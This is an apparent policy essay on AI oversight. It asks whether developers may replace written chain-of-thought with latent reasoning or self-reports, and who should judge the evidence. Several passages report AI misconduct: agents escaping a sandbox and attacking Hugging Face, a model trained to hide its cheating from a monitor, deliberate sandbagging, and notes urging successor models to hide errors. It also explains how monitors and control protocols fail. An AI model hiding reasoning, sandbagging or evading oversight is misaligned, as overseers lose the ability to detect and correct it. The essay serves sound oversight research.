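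Astra could set a precedent, which is one reason to be strict. Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. If five successive models each doubled the depth of the one before, the fifth would be 32 times as deep as the starting model, although each step looked modest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

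An incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, also gives a practical argument for keeping written reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Investigators can learn from this text months later, even if a monitor didn't catch the misbehaviour in time. Self-reports collected afterwards would be a poor substitute, since the models would be explaining an attack that people already knew about.

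Pachocki accepts that monitoring matters but would allow limited changes. He expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and says OpenAI can do things to strengthen it. On this view, a developer that refused to loop any layers would give up a cheaper model without preserving monitoring. The November study supports his premise, because better initial training also lets models write less. Looping may still be harmful, because if written reasoning is already weakening for other reasons, a developer has less room to weaken it further by choice.

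A more pessimistic view is that written reasoning can't last as a safeguard, so developers should focus on something else. OpenAI's forecast in the November study partly supports this view, as does a September essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that future models need to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. If a model did that reliably, its developer could depend less on reading its reasoning. But the developer would still need evidence that the model was reliable, and some of that evidence currently comes from the written reasoning. Preserving the text for a few more years could be worthwhile even if it eventually becomes useless.

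Google's clearest evidence comes from a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's analysis of the run from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention its cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26% while words related to cheating fell by 61%. In a comparable run after Google removed the pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

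Google's run wasn't part of any production model, but a developer could teach a model the same lesson by rewarding self-reports that looked good. The developer might also have no written reasoning left to check for the problem.

Anthropic's position on this trade is less clear. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of priority safety goals, has no goal for alignment, according to Cheng. Anthropic and Google both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose brief expresses a qualified preference for architectures that need written reasoning.

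### Limits that hold until monitoring improves

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a later OpenAI essay dated 22 November 2026, Pachocki asks developers across the industry to agree on limits they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is "the development of a successor to CoT monitors".

The main measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after its initial training. For each token in a set of texts that the model hasn't seen, researchers record the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

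log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where the last term is for the *N*th token. A lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean that the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37% and 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

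He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be. This is his main reason for setting limits on perplexity rather than on particular skills, since developers can't test for a skill they haven't thought of. He also thinks AI could greatly speed up research on initial training as soon as 2027, and that progress on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

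The proposal isn't yet specific enough to bind anyone. As Business Standard notes, Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Comparing companies would be difficult because OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other developers can't use. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and smaller tokens can be easier to predict.

A bigger problem is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and models learned to reason in that time. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

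The measure also misses some changes that affect monitorability. In the November study, reinforcement learning and model-generated data increased a model's control over its reasoning, and a limit on initial training wouldn't restrict either. A developer could also add more loops without exceeding the limit. Pachocki does say the limits should use other measurements too. The obvious candidates are those that revealed the change in Astra: how long a task the model can do without writing, how well it controls its reasoning, and how much a monitor misses.

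On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman made the proposal company policy. According to Anews, they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with a first threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They also say that OpenAI was put at a competitive disadvantage when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which is why they want common standards.

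This would put a heavier burden of proof on developers than example 3(a) did, because a developer with inconclusive evidence would have to stop at the limit instead of only having to record its decision. But the limit applies to building more powerful models, so it wouldn't clearly stop a developer from moving an existing model's reasoning out of the text if that model predicted text no better than the limit allowed.

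### What would make self-reports a successor

OpenAI already regards self-reports as a possible alternative to written reasoning for monitoring models. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It also says that monitoring needn't depend on written reasoning, and lists alternatives: activation monitoring, "confessions" (self-reports of misbehaviour) or a combination.

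Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's current system, in which probes look for patterns in the model's activations, other models then review its reasoning and actions, and agents then investigate whole transcripts. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Fairly modest evidence could justify adding self-reports to these layers, but replacing the layer that reads the reasoning would require the much larger comparison between miss rates.

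Such a comparison should concentrate on the cases that Astra's written reasoning no longer reveals. OpenAI's sandbagging test is almost ready to use as a known-answer test for this. The researchers know which questions Astra gets right when it tries, so they could ask it afterwards which ones it got wrong on purpose. They should use only questions that it almost always answers correctly, because some of its answers will change by chance. They should also include runs in which it tried its best, to see whether it says that honest mistakes were deliberate.

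The reports would have to remain reliable when the model knows that someone is reading them. A single message about a monitor made Astra write less reasoning, so researchers could add a similar message about the reports and check whether the model admits to hidden reasoning less often. If the reports mislead a monitor, as the written reasoning apparently did in the UK institute's simulation, the developer would be better off without them.

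The result will depend heavily on which model's reasoning the developer compares the self-reports with. Self-reports that revealed 15% of the deliberate errors in the sandbagging test would be better than Astra's reasoning but far worse than Sol's, which revealed nearly all of them. If OpenAI wants to replace the safeguard it used to have, it should compare the reports with Sol's reasoning.

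## Who should judge whether the evidence is sufficient

Self-reports could pass or fail depending on whether they have to match Sol's reasoning or Astra's, and at present OpenAI would make that choice. A good judge needs access to the models and their training records, the technical skill to interpret them, independence from the company that wants the change, and the power to stop it. A developer has all of these except independence. The outside groups that have tested OpenAI's models have had varying amounts of access and no power over what the company does.

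### The developer's own review

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI has shown that it can pause access to its own model when problems appear. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks. The staff saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. An outside judge would have struggled to act as quickly on a model that only employees were using.

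But giving up written reasoning might not trigger the framework's strictest rules. Those rules apply when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability, and replacing written reasoning with self-reports could make a model harder to monitor without raising its capability level.

OpenAI would also be judging a change that saves it money. In the earlier break-even example, a saving of $2 million a year justified a 2-point rise in the miss rate when each missed case cost $1 million. Suppose other people bear nine tenths of that cost, for example because the model breaks into another company's servers. A developer that counted only its own $100,000 per missed case would accept a 20-point rise, ten times too much, even if its staff did the sum honestly. The incentive to approve the change is stronger if hidden reasoning also makes the model more capable, because a developer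 that turns it down may fall behind its competitors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, when they make safety and security decisions. Under this rule, cheaper answers alone shouldn't justify weaker monitoring. However, the board might not treat a change of architecture as a safety decision, especially if engineers present it as a way to use fewer tokens.

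A safety case would make the company's reasoning easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, and traces its use to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI argued for requiring safety cases, and it already writes them for its own models.

A safety case for self-reports might claim that a monitor misses at most 2 percentage points more misbehaviour with them than with written reasoning. The developer would have to support several narrower claims:

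- The planted cases resemble the model's real work.
- The model still reports honestly when honesty costs it something.
- The people or programs marking the reports mark them correctly.
- The results apply to the version of the model now in use.

Setting the claims out like this helps a sceptical reader find the weakest one. But the company still chooses which evidence to include, so someone else has to do the checking.

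### Assessors working inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four research organisations, whose staff will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The newsletter thezvi gives the main terms and quotes the agreements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
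| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
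| Goodfire | Models' internal states during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to the question of replacing written reasoning. It will examine four claims about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them:

- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, don't produce it.
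- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, since a record without flags is reassuring only if the monitors could have noticed a model planning subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions, which people could read, advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

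Apollo Research had set out a slightly stronger version in October. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) said developers must be able to make four such claims to continue safely, the last being that subversive reasoning "would be detected". A monitor can overlook a plan that is easy to find in the text, so an assessment should also check whether OpenAI's monitor detects such reasoning.

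The October post also says that models' reasoning must remain legible. A developer that relied on self-reports would have to support the claim about detection some other way, because an assessor would have much less text to read. Apollo will receive any available reasoning from training runs. To assess a latent-reasoning model, Apollo would instead need known-answer tests and tools for reading hidden states. As announced, none of the four assessments compares self-reports with written reasoning.

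### What Apollo can see and publish

Apollo will also receive relevant code, datasets and training rewards, and can question intermediate versions of the models. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that self-reports failed an early test and that OpenAI left the result out of its safety case. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the engineer, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may then publish the engineer's claims only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish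 them independently, perhaps from the test records. If OpenAI won't confirm them, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two public reports, even if that material is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction limits what they can check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

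That arrangement is better than the one for a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

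A report on self-reports would also need to disclose any redactions. Suppose Apollo published a 2% miss rate but OpenAI removed the description of the planted cases. Outside readers couldn't tell whether the cases were hard, but if the redaction were disclosed, they would at least know why.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Many safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of that.

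Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly.

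OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors. According to Boise State Public Radio, the company also says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with the assessors, said they will have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

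An assessor can count the cases a monitor missed without reading the company's Slack messages. But the assessor also has to know how many versions of a model the developer tested before one passed. In the earlier example, ten versions that should have failed had about a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. If the official records don't list every attempt, an assessor may learn about the others only from employees' messages or from someone who remembers them. Employee-like access would therefore help most with finding what the company had left out.

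Timing is another reason for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is insufficient, partly because serious problems can arise during internal use before release. Developers choose an architecture even earlier, so by the time an assessor sees a finished latent-reasoning model, the developer has already paid to train it and has a strong reason to use it.

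The assessors' independence varies as well. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This doesn't show that Goodfire's findings will be biased, and its tools could be very useful for testing self-reports. But a company that helps OpenAI improve its training shouldn't also be the only judge of the result.

### What a small team can check

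Anthropic went further than OpenAI in October by giving METR employee-level access. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasted them with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said the agents had much worse judgement than people.

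A test of self-reports would also stretch a team of this size. In the earlier example, comparing them with written reasoning took about 5,600 planted cases, 2,800 per arm. If marking each case takes ten minutes, that is about 930 hours, nearly a quarter of the roughly 4,000 working hours six people have in four months. The 30,000 cases needed to support a miss rate under 0.01% would take 5,000 hours, more than the team has.

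The assessors could check a sample instead. If the developer marks all 5,600 cases and they re-mark 300 at random without finding an error, the error rate in the marking is probably below 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule as before. The assessors have to choose the sample themselves, after the developer has finished marking.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Assessors also need employees to be willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

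OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers it dismissed had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, it referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it doesn't dismiss people for that.

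The researchers dispute this account. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the company dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

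Wang's account is different. She said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. She wrote that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

In their open letter, the three said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source for The Information's article about OpenAI's less monitorable architectures. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

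OpenAI hasn't published evidence of the further breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute is still evidence that employees and their company can disagree about what staff may tell an assessor, and that employees can lose their jobs over it. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

Thezvi reports that the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Apollo's terms partly do this, since an employee on the approved list can speak with less fear of breaking a rule. But OpenAI chooses who is on the list, and the person who knows about a failed test may not be on it.

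### What public bodies can see and stop

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) gives the clearest example of a public body receiving this kind of evidence. Constantin says that the European Union's code of practice turns the monitorability reporting requested by the 2025 position paper into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A regulator would then have the developer's figures even if the public didn't. But the developer would be reporting to the office, not asking its permission, so if the office thought that self-reports were too weak a substitute for written reasoning, it would have to object through its general enforcement powers.

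OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, if the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That wording clearly applies to a model that evades its monitor, but less clearly to a company that changes a model so that the monitor has less to read.

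*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 company frameworks, notes that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a form of external accountability. If the law holds a developer to a framework it wrote itself, and that framework sets no limit on lost monitorability, the developer can comply while making its models much harder to monitor.

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to run the tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also tested whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use. A test of self-reports would have to include the same check. But the institute can't insist on access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes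 the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary.

Audits in Illinois from 2028 and a registry of auditors in California could make outside assessments more common and their quality easier to judge. But an audit would not stop a developer from giving up written reasoning unless the law made that change depend on the audit's result.

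California also sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit is a slow way to settle a technical question, but the restructuring agreement gives California an unusual argument if OpenAI's board ever approves weaker monitoring to save money.

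OpenAI cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as one reason for its November assessments. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is a safety control, so assessors could reasonably ask what happens when it has less to read. But the accord is voluntary and gives the assessors no veto.

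### A standard shared by the laboratories

A company that keeps written reasoning while its competitors abandon it may fall behind. A common standard would prevent this if every leading developer agreed to keep written reasoning until a substitute had passed the same test. Balesni was working across companies on preserving monitorability when OpenAI dismissed him. In its statement about the dismissals, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI".

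Companies writing such a standard by themselves would probably settle on a limit that the least cautious of them could accept. A loose limit would also benefit all of them, because it would let them spend less on tokens. A company that did not join could ignore the standard.

The standard would have to specify the test as well as the margin. Suppose two developers accept a 2-point margin. One plants cheating that a monitor can easily see from a model's actions, so the monitor catches nearly everything with or without a report. The other plants the kind of deliberate mistakes that Astra's reasoning concealed. The first model's self-reports could pass easily and the second's fail, even if they were equally good. Davies and Bearman found that companies already use different monitorability tests, so this could easily happen.

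| Possible judge | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Power to stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | High | Low, because it gains from the change | Yes |
| Embedded assessors | Partial, on terms the developer agrees to | High, but the teams are small | Partial, and lower if they also work for the developer | None, though they can publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | High | High | None |
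| EU AI Office | Reports that developers file | Not yet shown on this question | High | Only through its general powers |
| A standard written by the laboratories | Whatever members agree to share | High | Low if companies write it alone | Only over members that agree to be bound |

### Dividing the work

Since no candidate does well on every test, the best arrangement is to divide the work between them.

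A public body should set the threshold, or at least approve it. Developers and assessors can estimate how many cases a 2-point margin would let through, but whether that number is acceptable depends on how much risk other people should bear. British nuclear guidelines already limit the reliability that designers may assume for safety software. A similar rule for self-reports would specify the margin, the maximum number of missed cases, and the model whose written reasoning the self-reports must match. Until a public body has that authority, laboratories could write the rule with outside experts, as long as they publish it before testing starts.

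The developer should run the tests, because it has the computers and the hidden states, but the assessors should write the planted cases and keep them secret. Otherwise the developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes precedents. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps spare prompts for its AILuminate safety test so that it can replace the ones in use, and Google DeepMind staff have written that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts in such a test. The secure computation for another test, a confidential one on biosecurity, took just over a minute, but several days of simulated office work would be harder to protect.

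Assessors should see the raw material, including the transcripts, the reports, the hidden states and the results of every version the developer tested. MINT Research describes a framework in which AVERI, an auditing institute led by a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that credible audits need deep access. A government institute should be able to check the same records, so that the public doesn't have to rely on an assessor whose access depends on staying on good terms with the developer. The public could see the number of cases, misses, false alarms and failed versions, as well as what the developer redacted and why.

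The developer should keep its power to stop the change, because it can act within hours. But an outside assessor should be able to stop it too, and current arrangements give no assessor that power. A developer could grant a limited form of it now by promising to restore written reasoning unless an outside assessor confirms the results for each new version of the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hold the company's leadership to such a promise, and a law could later give a regulator the power to enforce it. The developer would also have to keep a model that reasons in text ready for use, since nobody can quickly restore written reasoning to a design that no longer needs it.
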